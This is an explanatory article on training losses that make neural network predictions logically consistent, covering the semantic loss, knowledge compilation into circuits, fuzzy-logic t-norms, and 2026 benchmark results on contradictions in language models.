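# Training losses that impose logical consistency on neural network predictions

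## What it means for a network's predictions to be logically consistent

A set of predictions is logically consistent when it breaks none of the rules that should hold among them. For example, predicting that an albatross is a bird and that every bird is an animal is inconsistent with predicting that an albatross is not an animal. Standard neural network training does not rule out such contradictions, and networks that do well on single questions still produce them. Several groups of researchers have therefore added a penalty for contradictions to the training loss. Their methods differ, but all start from a constraint, which is a logical formula that several predictions must jointly satisfy, such as "if A then B".

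A neural network processes an input, such as a question, using many adjustable parameters, and its last layer outputs a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The prediction is usually the most probable answer. During training, a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Fine-tuning means training such a network further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

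### Connectives and constraint types

"A and B" is true when both statements are true, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is false. "A implies B", written A → B, is false only when A (the antecedent) is true and B (the consequent) is false. An implication with a false antecedent is therefore true. For example, "if a trout is a bird, then a trout is an animal" holds trivially because a trout is not a bird. A ↔ B is true when both statements have the same truth value.

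| Constraint | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | exactly one of A and "not A" is true | "An albatross is an organism"; "An albatross is not an organism" |
| Implication | A → B | if it is a bird, it is an animal |
| Contrapositive | not B → not A | if it is not an animal, it is not a bird |
| Symmetry | A stands to B as B stands to A | if one sentence contradicts another, the reverse also holds |
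| Transitivity | A → B and B → C together give A → C | a magpie is a bird, birds have wings, so a magpie has wings |
| Paraphrase | A ↔ A′ | "Is an albatross a bird?"; "Does the albatross belong to the birds?" |

Large models have given inconsistent answers to simple questions. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that the language model LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The magpie example in the table comes from *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that cites the question-answering model Macaw. Macaw answered "yes" to the two premises and "no" to the conclusion.

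The contrapositive is logically equivalent to the implication, but it has its own row because, as Calanzone and colleagues point out, a model that satisfies an implication may not satisfy its contrapositive. The network receives "is an albatross a bird?" and "is an albatross not a bird?" as different strings of words.

Transitivity also applies to judgements about pairs of sentences. In natural language inference, a network decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. If P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which John is on a train to Berlin (P), which entails that he is travelling to Berlin (H), which contradicts the claim that he is having lunch in Berlin (Z). One model tested in the paper got this triple wrong, and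 a more accurate one built on the language model BERT broke the rule in about 46% of the triples where the rule's conditions held.

### Being right and being consistent

Accuracy is the share of labelled questions that a model answers correctly. Factuality is how well the model's answers agree with a reference set of true and false statements. Logical consistency requires only that the answers violate none of the stated constraints, so false answers can be consistent.

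Logical consistency is different from accuracy. Suppose a model is asked whether an albatross is a fish, whether it is not a fish, whether it has gills, and whether it is a living thing. The first two answers must differ, and being a fish implies having gills. The answers "yes, no, yes, yes" satisfy both constraints, even though the first three are false. If the model instead answers "no, no, no, yes", it gets three of the four right but violates the negation constraint. If all of a model's answers are true, they satisfy every constraint that is true of the world. Violating such a constraint therefore shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, and a researcher can detect the violation without knowing the correct labels.

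Self-consistency here means consistency among a model's own answers, whether or not they are true. To check an implication for self-consistency, a researcher takes the antecedent from the model's own answer, even if that answer is wrong. Other checks take the antecedent from a knowledge base, which might record that an albatross is a bird, and require the model to affirm the consequent. "Self-consistency" is also commonly used to mean agreement among repeated samples of the answer to one prompt, as in Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), *Is This Your Final Answer?*. A model can give the same answer to a prompt every time and still contradict that answer when responding to a different prompt.

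### Two ways to count violations

Li and colleagues defined the two rates that much of the later literature relies on. Let N be the number of examples, where an example may be a group of related questions. Let V be the number of examples on which at least one constraint fails, and M the number on which at least one antecedent holds according to the model. Then

global violation rate: ρ = V / N

conditional violation rate: τ = V / M

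The table below gives invented predictions for ten examples, with the single constraint "if it is a bird, it is an animal".

| Example | "Is it a bird?" | "Is it an animal?" | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | holds |
| Heron | yes | yes | holds |
| Albatross | yes | no | fails |
| Penguin | no | yes | holds trivially |
| Bat | yes | yes | holds |
| Rubber duck | yes | no | fails |
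| Trout | no | yes | holds trivially |
| Oak | no | no | holds trivially |
| Daffodil | no | no | holds trivially |
| Computer | no | no | holds trivially |

The constraint fails on the albatross and the rubber duck, so ρ = 2/10 = 20%. The model answers "yes" to the bird question five times, so τ = 2/5 = 40%. Sixteen of the twenty answers are true. The errors on the penguin and the bat don't count as violations in either rate, because they don't violate the constraint.

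Now suppose that further training changes the bird answer to "no" for the sparrow, the heron, the bat and the rubber duck. Only the albatross still satisfies the antecedent, and it violates the constraint. The global rate ρ falls to 1/10, or 10%, while the conditional rate τ rises to 1/1, or 100%. Accuracy is unchanged, because the model is now wrong about the sparrow and the heron but right about the bat and the rubber duck. A paper that reported only ρ could present this as a halving of inconsistency, even though the model now violates the constraint every time it answers that something is a bird. Li and colleagues ask for both rates for this reason. The conditional rate alone would also be insufficient, since it doesn't reflect how often the antecedent holds in a given dataset. If the model answered "no" to the bird question for every example, ρ would be zero and τ would be undefined.

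A label can also be written as a constraint whose antecedent is always true and whose consequent is the correct answer. Both rates then equal the ordinary error rate.

### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions in place

Cross-entropy over a dataset is a sum with one term for each labelled answer, so no term compares two answers. Suppose the statements "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is an animal" are both labelled "yes". If a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first statement and 0.4 for the second, its answers contradict each other, because every bird is an animal. If the two probabilities are swapped, the answers are consistent, because the network now answers "no" to the first statement. The total loss is about 1.02 and the accuracy is one out of two in both cases, so gradient descent on this loss does not favour the consistent network.

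A network that fitted consistent labels for every statement would make consistent predictions, but nobody can label every negation, paraphrase and consequence of every fact. Unlabelled statements add no term to the loss, so training changes the answers to them only because the network uses the same parameters for all questions.

Language models have the same difficulty, although they learn from text instead of labelled facts. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When driving, it is not safe to drink", for which "alcohol" is a sensible next word. Training on that sentence raises the probability of "alcohol" in that context, but doesn't directly lower it after "When driving, it is safe to drink", because no term in the loss relates the two contexts. Any consistency a language model has must come indirectly, from regularities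 in the text and from shared parameters.

Cheng and colleagues describe how solvers can instead repair a network's answers after training, without changing the network. A solver is a program that searches for the lowest-penalty set of changes that satisfies all constraints.

### Contradictions in the models of 2026

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) measures how much consistency arises indirectly. Its benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations: a double negation, a plain negation (which reverses the expected answer), a contrapositive and, as a control, a change to the passive voice. A family counts as consistent only when the model answers all five questions correctly. In runs from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions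 correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the families. It did worst on the contrapositive, with 72.4% correct, compared with 98.7% for the passive voice. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families, and o4-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, on 96.9%.

Having five questions in each family explains little of the gap, since five independent answers at 98.9% accuracy each would still get about 95% of families fully right. The more serious objection is that the score doesn't distinguish error from contradiction. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% of families, because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250, always wrongly. A model that gave this answer to all five versions of a question would be wrong but self-consistent, and CRTBench would still count the family as a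 failure.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a conditional violation rate. Yoon and colleagues inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. The eight models did so in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, whereas one would hope for the opposite if they used their knowledge of the answer to exclude it. The questions are odd, and a human reader in a hurry might take the "not" for a slip, although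 Yoon and colleagues screened them for grammar and ambiguity.

In both tests, the trouble came more from logical operations than from wording. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found a similar pattern by comparing the probability a model gives to a claim being true with the probability it gives to the claim being false. When the models could see the relevant evidence, the two probabilities were exactly consistent in 215 of 288 pairs for a Qwen model and 210 of 288 for a Llama model. In every model tested, the average inconsistency was larger than the change a paraphrase produced.

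The evidence is divided on whether larger models are more consistent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, found that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their stated beliefs more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that outwardly incompatible responses, such as giving an event a probability of 60% and then refusing a favourable bet on it, are much rarer in the most capable models. However, Richardson and colleagues tested whether the token probabilities of pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters satisfied a constraint better than coin flips would. For negation, they did so in only 16% to 23% of examples, with little change across sizes. For implication, the share fell from about 80% in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 45% in the largest. Those scores depend on a rescaling of the raw token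 probabilities, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The models are also small by current standards, but the results make it unsafe to assume that scale alone removes every kind of contradiction.

### Surface and internal consistency

All of these measurements concern surface consistency, the consistency of the answers a model gives. Smolin and Wilder call the most capable models "internally coherent", but they infer this from outputs alone, so their finding also concerns surface consistency as defined here. Internal consistency concerns the hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A network is internally consistent when the information its activations encode about a group of statements satisfies the constraints. Researchers examine this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such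 as truth from the activations, and comparing its predictions across the statements.

A model's answers can be inconsistent when its internal states are not, and the reverse can also happen. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model of 600 million parameters 1,200 candidate conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, and almost always answered "yes" to the negated question too, so it contradicted itself on nearly every conclusion. Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite case, in a guessing game where a model secretly picks an animal and answers questions about it. The model's choice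 may drift from a polar bear to a panda halfway through while every answer so far remains true of both, so a reader could not detect the change from the transcript.

This matters for training because the losses in question are computed from the network's outputs. Their gradients reach every layer, but the correction stops once the outputs comply, whichever parameters changed to make them do so. Such a loss may therefore change only the outputs. Fine-tuning that was not aimed at consistency has already had roughly this effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that it corrected two models' answers to negated statements, even though probes could already identify the truth of those statements perfectly from the activations, which therefore needed no repair. It is harder to determine whether a consistency loss could repair activations that did need it, or would only teach the last layers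 to give compatible answers. Probes alone cannot settle this because, as Villuri and colleagues note, following earlier work on probing, a classifier's success at reading a property from the activations does not show that the network uses that property when it answers.

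## The semantic loss: penalising the probability that a constraint fails

The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that randomly drawn truth values satisfy the constraint. Each statement's truth value is drawn independently, with the network's probability for that statement as the chance of "true". *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as an extra term for any ordinary training loss.

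### The definition, term by term

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the statements, p₁ to pₙ the probabilities that the network gives them, and α the constraint. An assignment x gives a truth value to every statement. Then

P(x) = ∏ pᵢ (over the statements true in x) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (over the statements false in x)

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ P(x) (over every x that satisfies α)

The first line is the probability that independent coin flips produce exactly the assignment x. The sum in the second line adds up these probabilities for all assignments that satisfy the constraint, so it is the probability that the constraint holds. The negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") leaves a constant factor open, which a researcher sets through a weight w:

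total loss = ordinary loss + w × semantic loss

The semantic loss doesn't use labels, so it can also train the network on unlabelled inputs. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that this makes such terms well suited to semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training inputs have labels. The loss assumes that the coin flips are independent, and a later section covers the bias this introduces.

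### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Xu and colleagues derive the definition from a list of axioms. One axiom is monotonicity: if every assignment that satisfies α also satisfies β, the loss for α must be at least as large as the loss for β, whatever the network's probabilities are. For example, "the albatross is a bird and can fly" is stricter than "the albatross can fly", so its loss can't be smaller.

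Under the identity axiom, the loss is zero when every output is exactly 0 or 1 and the constraint requires those same values. Together with monotonicity, this means that any set of 0/1 outputs that satisfies the constraint has zero loss, even if the outputs are wrong.

Label-literal correspondence requires the loss for a constraint that consists of a single statement to be proportional to the cross-entropy loss for the equivalent label. The loss for "X is true" must therefore be proportional to −log p, and the loss for "X is false" to −log(1 − p).

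By the uniqueness theorem, the semantic loss is the only function that satisfies all the axioms, up to a constant factor. Under a further axiom, the losses of constraints on separate statements add up. A complete assignment x is a list of single statements, so its loss must be −log P(x), up to that constant. Any constraint is equivalent to an "or" over the assignments that satisfy it, and no two of these can hold at once. Under the last axiom, exponential additivity, the values of e^(−loss) for mutually exclusive constraints add up, given a suitable choice of the constant. The loss of any constraint is therefore the negative logarithm of the sum of P(x) over its satisfying assignments, which is the definition of the semantic loss.

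The theorem depends mainly on exponential additivity, which amounts to requiring that e^(−loss) behave like a probability. There is little reason to accept this requirement without reading the network's outputs as independent probabilities. The theorem therefore shows that the semantic loss is the only choice under that reading, but leaves open whether other penalties might train a network better.

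Monotonicity also explains why equivalent formulas get the same loss. If α and β are equivalent, each entails the other, so neither loss can be smaller. For example, "A implies B", "not A, or B" and "not B implies not A" have the same satisfying assignments, so they have the same loss. Penalties built from fuzzy logic, covered in the next section, can differ between equivalent formulas.

This equivalence does not by itself make a language model respect contrapositives. In the formula, "not B" has probability 1 − p(B), but the model assigns the negated sentence its own probability, p(C), where C is a separate variable. The loss for "A implies B" does not depend on p(C) unless the constraint also states that exactly one of B and C is true.

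### One implication worked through

Suppose a network gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross can fly" a probability of 0.2, and the constraint is that the first implies the second.

| Bird | Can fly | Probability | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | holds |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | fails |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | holds |
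| false | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | holds |

The constraint holds with probability 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.28, or equivalently 1 − 0.9 × 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.27.

Now write a for the antecedent's probability, b for the consequent's, and P = 1 − a(1 − b) for the probability that the constraint holds. Differentiating −ln P gives

∂L/∂a = (1 − b) / P = 0.8 / 0.28 = +2.86

∂L/∂b = −a / P = −0.9 / 0.28 = −3.21

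A network doesn't adjust probabilities directly. Its last layer computes a logit, an unbounded number z, and converts it to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of that conversion is p(1 − p), so the gradients for the logits are

antecedent: 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.86 = +0.26

consequent: 0.2 × 0.8 × (−3.21) = −0.51

Gradient descent lowers the predicted probability that the albatross is a bird and raises the predicted probability that it can fly. One step of size 1 on the logits changes these probabilities from 0.9 and 0.2 to about 0.87 and 0.29, which raises the probability that the constraint holds from 0.28 to 0.38.

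In this example, the consequent's logit changes twice as fast as the antecedent's. In general, the ratio of the consequent's logit gradient to the antecedent's is b to (1 − a), so the less certain prediction changes faster. If the network had given "can fly" a probability of only 0.02, the ratio would be 0.02 to 0.1, and the loss would lower the logit for "is a bird" five times as fast as it raised the logit for "can fly". The calculation doesn't depend on which statement is true. Lowering the probabilities of antecedents can also reduce a model's global violation rate without reducing its conditional violation rate.

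A label on the antecedent can counteract this. If the training data label "an albatross is a bird" as true, cross-entropy adds −0.1 to the gradient for its logit. With w = 0.25, the total gradient is about −0.04, so the predicted probability that the albatross is a bird rises. The total is about +0.03 with w = 0.5, and the probability falls despite the label.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) ran into the problem in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*. They trained a network to generate Super Mario Bros. levels, with implications such as "if this tile is the top left of a pipe, the tile below must be the left side of the pipe's body". With a large weight on the semantic loss, the generator could satisfy every implication by drawing no pipes. They therefore trained without the loss at first, then gradually raised its weight. The resulting generator produced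 valid levels almost twice as often as one trained without the constraint, while keeping about 82% of the pipe tiles.

Richardson and colleagues use the gradient to compare constraints. They measure how informative a constraint is by how rarely fair coin flips would satisfy it. An implication holds in three of four cases and carries 0.415 bits, while a list of n correct labels holds in one of 2ⁿ cases and carries n bits. They show that this quantity appears as a factor in the gradient, and suggest that replacing ordinary next-word training with looser constraints may not give a stronger learning signal. They did not train a model to test this. In their formula the factor also cancels against another term, leaving the gradient of P, divided by P, as in the albatross calculation.

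### The cost of the sum, and how circuits reduce it

Two statements have four possible assignments, and n statements have 2ⁿ. A grid of four by four points has 24 edges between neighbours, so a network that marks each edge as on or off the path has about 16.8 million possible outputs. A network that marks each square of a 12 by 12 map in the same way has more than 10⁴³.

The sum in the semantic loss is a weighted model count. It counts the assignments that satisfy the formula (its "models"), weighting each by its probability. Computing it is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula.

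Knowledge compilation avoids this problem for many formulas. Before training, a program rewrites the constraint as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates whose inputs are single statements or their negations. It then replaces each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition. For a suitable circuit, the output is the probability that the constraint holds.

The circuit has to have the right form. If one writes the albatross constraint as "not A, or B" and simply adds, the result is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30 instead of 0.28. The sum counts the case where A is false and B is true twice. The compiler can instead write the constraint as "(A and B), or not A":

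| Part of the circuit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| not A | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| (A and B), or not A | 0.18 + 0.10 | 0.28 |

Addition is correct here because the two branches of the "or" can never both be true, a property called determinism. Multiplication is correct because the inputs of the "and" share no statements, a property called decomposability, which makes them independent under the coin-flip assumption. Circuits are often also smooth, which means that all branches of an "or" mention the same statements. The compiler could make this circuit smooth by writing "not A" as "not A, and (B or not B)", which multiplies 0.10 by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and so leaves the probability unchanged.

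A second pass, from the top of the circuit down, computes the gradient. The value at the top is ab + (1 − a), whose derivatives are b − 1 = −0.8 with respect to a and a = 0.9 with respect to b. Dividing both by −0.28 gives +2.86 and −3.21 again. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

A circuit reduces the computation by reusing partial results. For the constraint that exactly one of n statements is true, the sum written out directly has n terms of n factors each, so the work grows with n². A circuit can instead process the statements in order, tracking the probability that none so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. Updating both takes only a few multiplications per statement, so the work grows with n.

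In the worst case, the compiled circuit is exponentially larger than the formula, so compilation does not remove the difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues say that constraints in practice usually have enough repeated structure to avoid this, but *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed problems from one of its benchmarks because the circuits became too large.

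### Image classification with few labels

Xu and colleagues first tested the loss on image classification, with the constraint that exactly one class is true for each image. Softmax, the usual last layer of a classifier, makes the class probabilities add up to 1, but this alone does not bring the semantic loss to zero. The loss treats the classes as independent, so if two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, exactly one is true only half the time, and the loss is 0.69. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 0.02. On an unlabelled image, the loss is therefore lower for confident predictions, whichever class they pick.

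Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They removed the labels from all but 100 training images and ran each experiment ten times. A network trained only on the labelled images classified 78.5% of the test images correctly. Adding the semantic loss on the unlabelled images raised this to 98.4%. The ladder network, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 98.9%.

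Most of this gain probably has little to do with logic. Xu and colleagues also tried a standard entropy penalty, which discourages spread-out probabilities and uses no logical formula. It reached 96.3%, a gain of nearly 18 points compared with the semantic loss's 20. With 1,000 labels the two methods were closer still, at 98.3% for the entropy penalty and 98.8% for the semantic loss.

On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, accuracy with 100 labels rose from 69.5% to 86.7%, compared with 81.5% for the ladder network. Xu and colleagues report no result with an entropy penalty for this dataset, so it is unknown how much the constraint itself contributed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy with 4,000 labels rose from 77.1% to 81.8% in a single run.

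When all training images had labels, the semantic loss made almost no difference on any of the three datasets. A network that fits its labels already gives one confident answer per image, so the constraint holds and the semantic loss is close to zero.

### Paths and rankings

The other experiments from 2018 used constraints that a network rarely satisfies by fitting labels alone. In the path task, the network received a four-by-four grid with a third of its edges missing, plus a start and an end point, and marked the edges of the shortest path between them. The constraint required the marked edges to form a single path between those points. The dataset had 1,600 examples. In the ranking task, the network received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and predicted that person's ranking of four others, using data from 5,000 people. It had 16 outputs, one for each combination of sushi type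 and position, and the constraint required them to form a valid ordering. Xu and colleagues deliberately used small networks for both tasks because they wanted to show the effect of the loss, not achieve the best possible scores.

| Task | Measure | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | whole output correct (exact match) | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Path | constraint satisfied | 7.0% | 69.9% |
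| Path | single outputs correct | 85.9% | 83.1% |
| Ranking | whole output correct (exact match) | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Ranking | constraint satisfied | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Ranking | single outputs correct | 75.8% | 72.4% |

Exact match and constraint satisfaction are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues write that the ranking network trained without the semantic loss produced a valid ordering in only 1% of cases, but 1% is its exact-match score. Their table gives 2.7% for valid orderings.

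The loss raised exact match substantially, but it raised the share of valid outputs much more. With the loss, about 41% of the test outputs in each task were valid but wrong, compared with under 2% without it. The path network produced few valid paths without the loss, and 80% of those were correct. With the loss it produced many more, of which 41% were correct. Accuracy on single outputs fell by about three points in both tasks. For the path task, Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss working against cross-entropy.

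### Variants

The semantic loss is indifferent to how the network spreads its probability over the valid outputs. In the albatross example, the three valid assignments have shares of 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29 of the valid probability. A network could bring the loss to zero and stay just as undecided between them. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, add a second penalty for this indecision. It is the entropy of the distribution over valid outputs:

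H = −Σ P(x | α) log P(x | α) (over every x that satisfies α)

Here P(x | α) is the probability of x divided by the total probability of the valid assignments. For the albatross, H is 0.83. An even split over the three valid assignments would give 1.10, and certainty in one of them would give 0. An ordinary entropy penalty could also fall as the network became more confident in the invalid assignment, which is currently the most probable of the four at 0.72. The same kind of circuit computes H in time proportional to the circuit's size.

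In the path task, adding this penalty to the semantic loss raised constraint satisfaction from 69.9% to 91.6%, but exact match only from 28.5% to 30.1%. In the ranking task, constraint satisfaction rose from 69.8% to 96.0% and exact match from 15.0% to 18.2%. (The semantic loss alone did better here than in 2018, when 55.3% of its rankings were valid.) Making a network favour one valid output evidently does little to make that output the right one. The two measures rose by more similar amounts in a third task, in which a larger network predicted the minimum-weight route across terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. Exact match rose from 50.9% to 55.0% and constraint satisfaction from 67.4% to 69.8%.

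Ahmed and colleagues also tested both losses on text, by having a network label the entities in a sentence and the relation between them. The constraint stated which types of entity each relation allows. They measured performance by F1, which balances missed answers against false ones and has a maximum of 100. With three labelled examples per relation on the news-and-conversation dataset ACE05, F1 was 4.9 without a constraint, 12.0 with the semantic loss and 14.7 with the entropy term added. The gains were smaller and less consistent on SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts, where the entropy term slightly lowered the score with three or five labelled examples. Ahmed and colleagues write that the semantic loss beat a fuzzy-logic penalty "across the board", but in their table the fuzzy penalty is marginally ahead on SciERC with three and with fifteen examples.

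Models that generate text token by token need a different change, because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The coin-flip formula therefore no longer gives the probability of a whole output, and a circuit can't just multiply its inputs. The pseudo-semantic loss, which Kareem Ahmed, Kai-Wei Chang and Guy Van den Broeck proposed in 2023, replaces the exact probability with a local approximation. It draws one output from the model and computes each token's probability given all the other tokens in that output. Treating these probabilities as independent makes the circuit usable again, but the estimate is reliable only for outputs close to the one drawn. When the constraint concerns a language model's answers to several separate questions, the original loss applies unchanged, as a later section describes.

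All of these losses only encourage the constraint. After training, the network predicts without consulting the formula and can still violate it. A semantic probabilistic layer puts the constraint into the prediction itself. As Bortolotti and colleagues describe it, the layer sets the probability of every invalid output to zero and rescales the rest:

p(y | x, K) = q(y | x) × c(y) / Z

Here x is the network's input, y a possible output and K the constraint. The network's own distribution is q, the factor c is zero for invalid outputs, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If q treats the output variables as independent and c is 1 for valid outputs, the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of Z. For the albatross, Z is 0.28. The layer predicts "bird and can fly", with a probability of 0.64, whereas the unconstrained network would have predicted a bird that cannot fly.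 To guarantee valid outputs, the layer must run the circuit at every prediction, while the semantic loss needs it only during training.

### Constraints written by language models

Until recently, an expert in logic had to write the formula. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can write it instead. They gave each model a description of a task in ordinary language and a list of variables with their meanings. The model wrote a short program stating the constraint, and software turned the program into a formula and then a circuit. The benchmark has 18 tasks, including digit arithmetic, sudoku, driving scenes and the sushi rankings. With detailed descriptions, the strongest of three models, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a formula exactly equivalent to the expert's on 16 of the 18 tasks. Of the two smaller models, one produced no usable formula for six tasks and the other for seven.

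Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with these formulas and with the expert ones, five times per task. They measured consistency as the share of test predictions that satisfy the expert's formula, which is 1 minus the global violation rate. The table gives results for five tasks with the expert formulas. Each cell lists consistency and then F1, both from 0 to 1.

| Task | No constraint | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
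|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.06 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.23 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Driving scenes (ROAD-R) | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.31 |
| Warcraft routes | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kand-Logic) | 0.19 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.70 |

The semantic loss made the sushi rankings far more consistent but barely raised F1, much as in 2018. On sudoku, it raised F1 considerably, but more than three quarters of the grids still broke a rule. On the shape patterns, it improved consistency and F1 very little. The layer always satisfied the constraint, but its F1 was lower than the semantic loss's on sudoku and the shape patterns.

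Formulas written by a language model worked about as well as the expert's when the two were equivalent. For sudoku, consistency was 0.26 with the formula from gpt-oss-120b and 0.42 with the one from the much smaller qwen3-8b. Equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss, so their wording can't explain this difference, which is more likely to reflect chance variation between training runs. Differences of this size between methods on sudoku may also be due to chance.

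The harm done by a wrong formula depended on the kind of error. Formulas that were too permissive, allowing all valid outputs and some invalid ones, rarely reduced consistency. On CIFAR-10, formulas that allowed about 19 times too many outputs still raised consistency by 0.02, since even a loose constraint excludes some mistakes and the labels help to exclude others. On the Warcraft maps, F1 fell by 0.16 with one permissive formula, but the results varied so much between runs that the formula may not have been the cause.

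A formula that is too strict excludes valid outputs, including some training labels. For those labels, cross-entropy raises the probability of the correct answer while the semantic loss lowers it. In a second, smaller version of the shape task, qwen3-8b wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid outputs. Consistency fell from 0.66 to 0.42, and F1 fell by 0.05.

Errors of this kind became common when Bortolotti and colleagues gave the language models less detailed descriptions. Only 22 of the 41 formulas usable for training were exactly right. The average gain in consistency fell from about 0.10 to 0.03 for two of the models and became a loss of 0.02 for the third. In the worst case, a formula allowed as many outputs as the expert's but not the same set, and consistency fell from 0.91 to 0.02.

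A formula that excludes valid outputs can do more harm in a semantic probabilistic layer than in the semantic loss, because the layer gives every excluded output a probability of zero, even when the labels mark it as correct. For the driving scenes, qwen3-8b wrote a formula from the short description that excluded valid outputs and allowed invalid ones. The network trained with the semantic loss had a consistency of 0.38 and an F1 of 0.25, slightly below its F1 of 0.27 without any constraint. With the layer, no prediction satisfied the expert's formula, and F1 was 0.03.

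## Losses built from fuzzy logic, and their tests on sentence inference

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If a network's probabilities serve as these degrees, simple arithmetic can replace "and", "or" and "implies", and any rule becomes a function that gradient descent can optimize. Scoring a formula takes one operation per connective, without summing over assignments or compiling a circuit. The drawbacks are that equivalent formulas can get different scores, and that some versions of the arithmetic give the network almost nothing to learn from.

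### How a t-norm turns a rule into a function

A t-norm is a function T that replaces "and". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) defines it by four conditions: the order of the inputs doesn't matter, their grouping doesn't matter, raising an input never lowers the output, and T(1, a) = a. These conditions ensure that T matches ordinary "and" when all inputs are 0 or 1. Infinitely many functions meet them, but most work on neural networks uses the product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz t-norms.

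The other connectives follow from the t-norm. "Not A" has the value 1 − a. "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)", so its value is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). "A implies B" can be defined in two ways. The first rewrites it as "(not A) or B". The second, called the residuum, is the largest truth value z for which T(a, z) is at most b. With the product t-norm, T(a, z) is az, so the residuum is 1 if a ≤ b and b/a otherwise.

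| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ab | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) |
| A implies B, as "not A, or B" | 1 − a + ab | max(1 − a, b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| A implies B, as residuum | min(1, b/a) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

For the albatross, with a = 0.9 for "is a bird" and b = 0.2 for "can fly", the "not A, or B" row gives 0.28, 0.20 and 0.30. The semantic loss also uses the product value, 0.28, because each statement appears only once in the formula and the product t-norm multiplies probabilities as if they were independent. The residuum row gives 0.22, 0.20 and 0.30.

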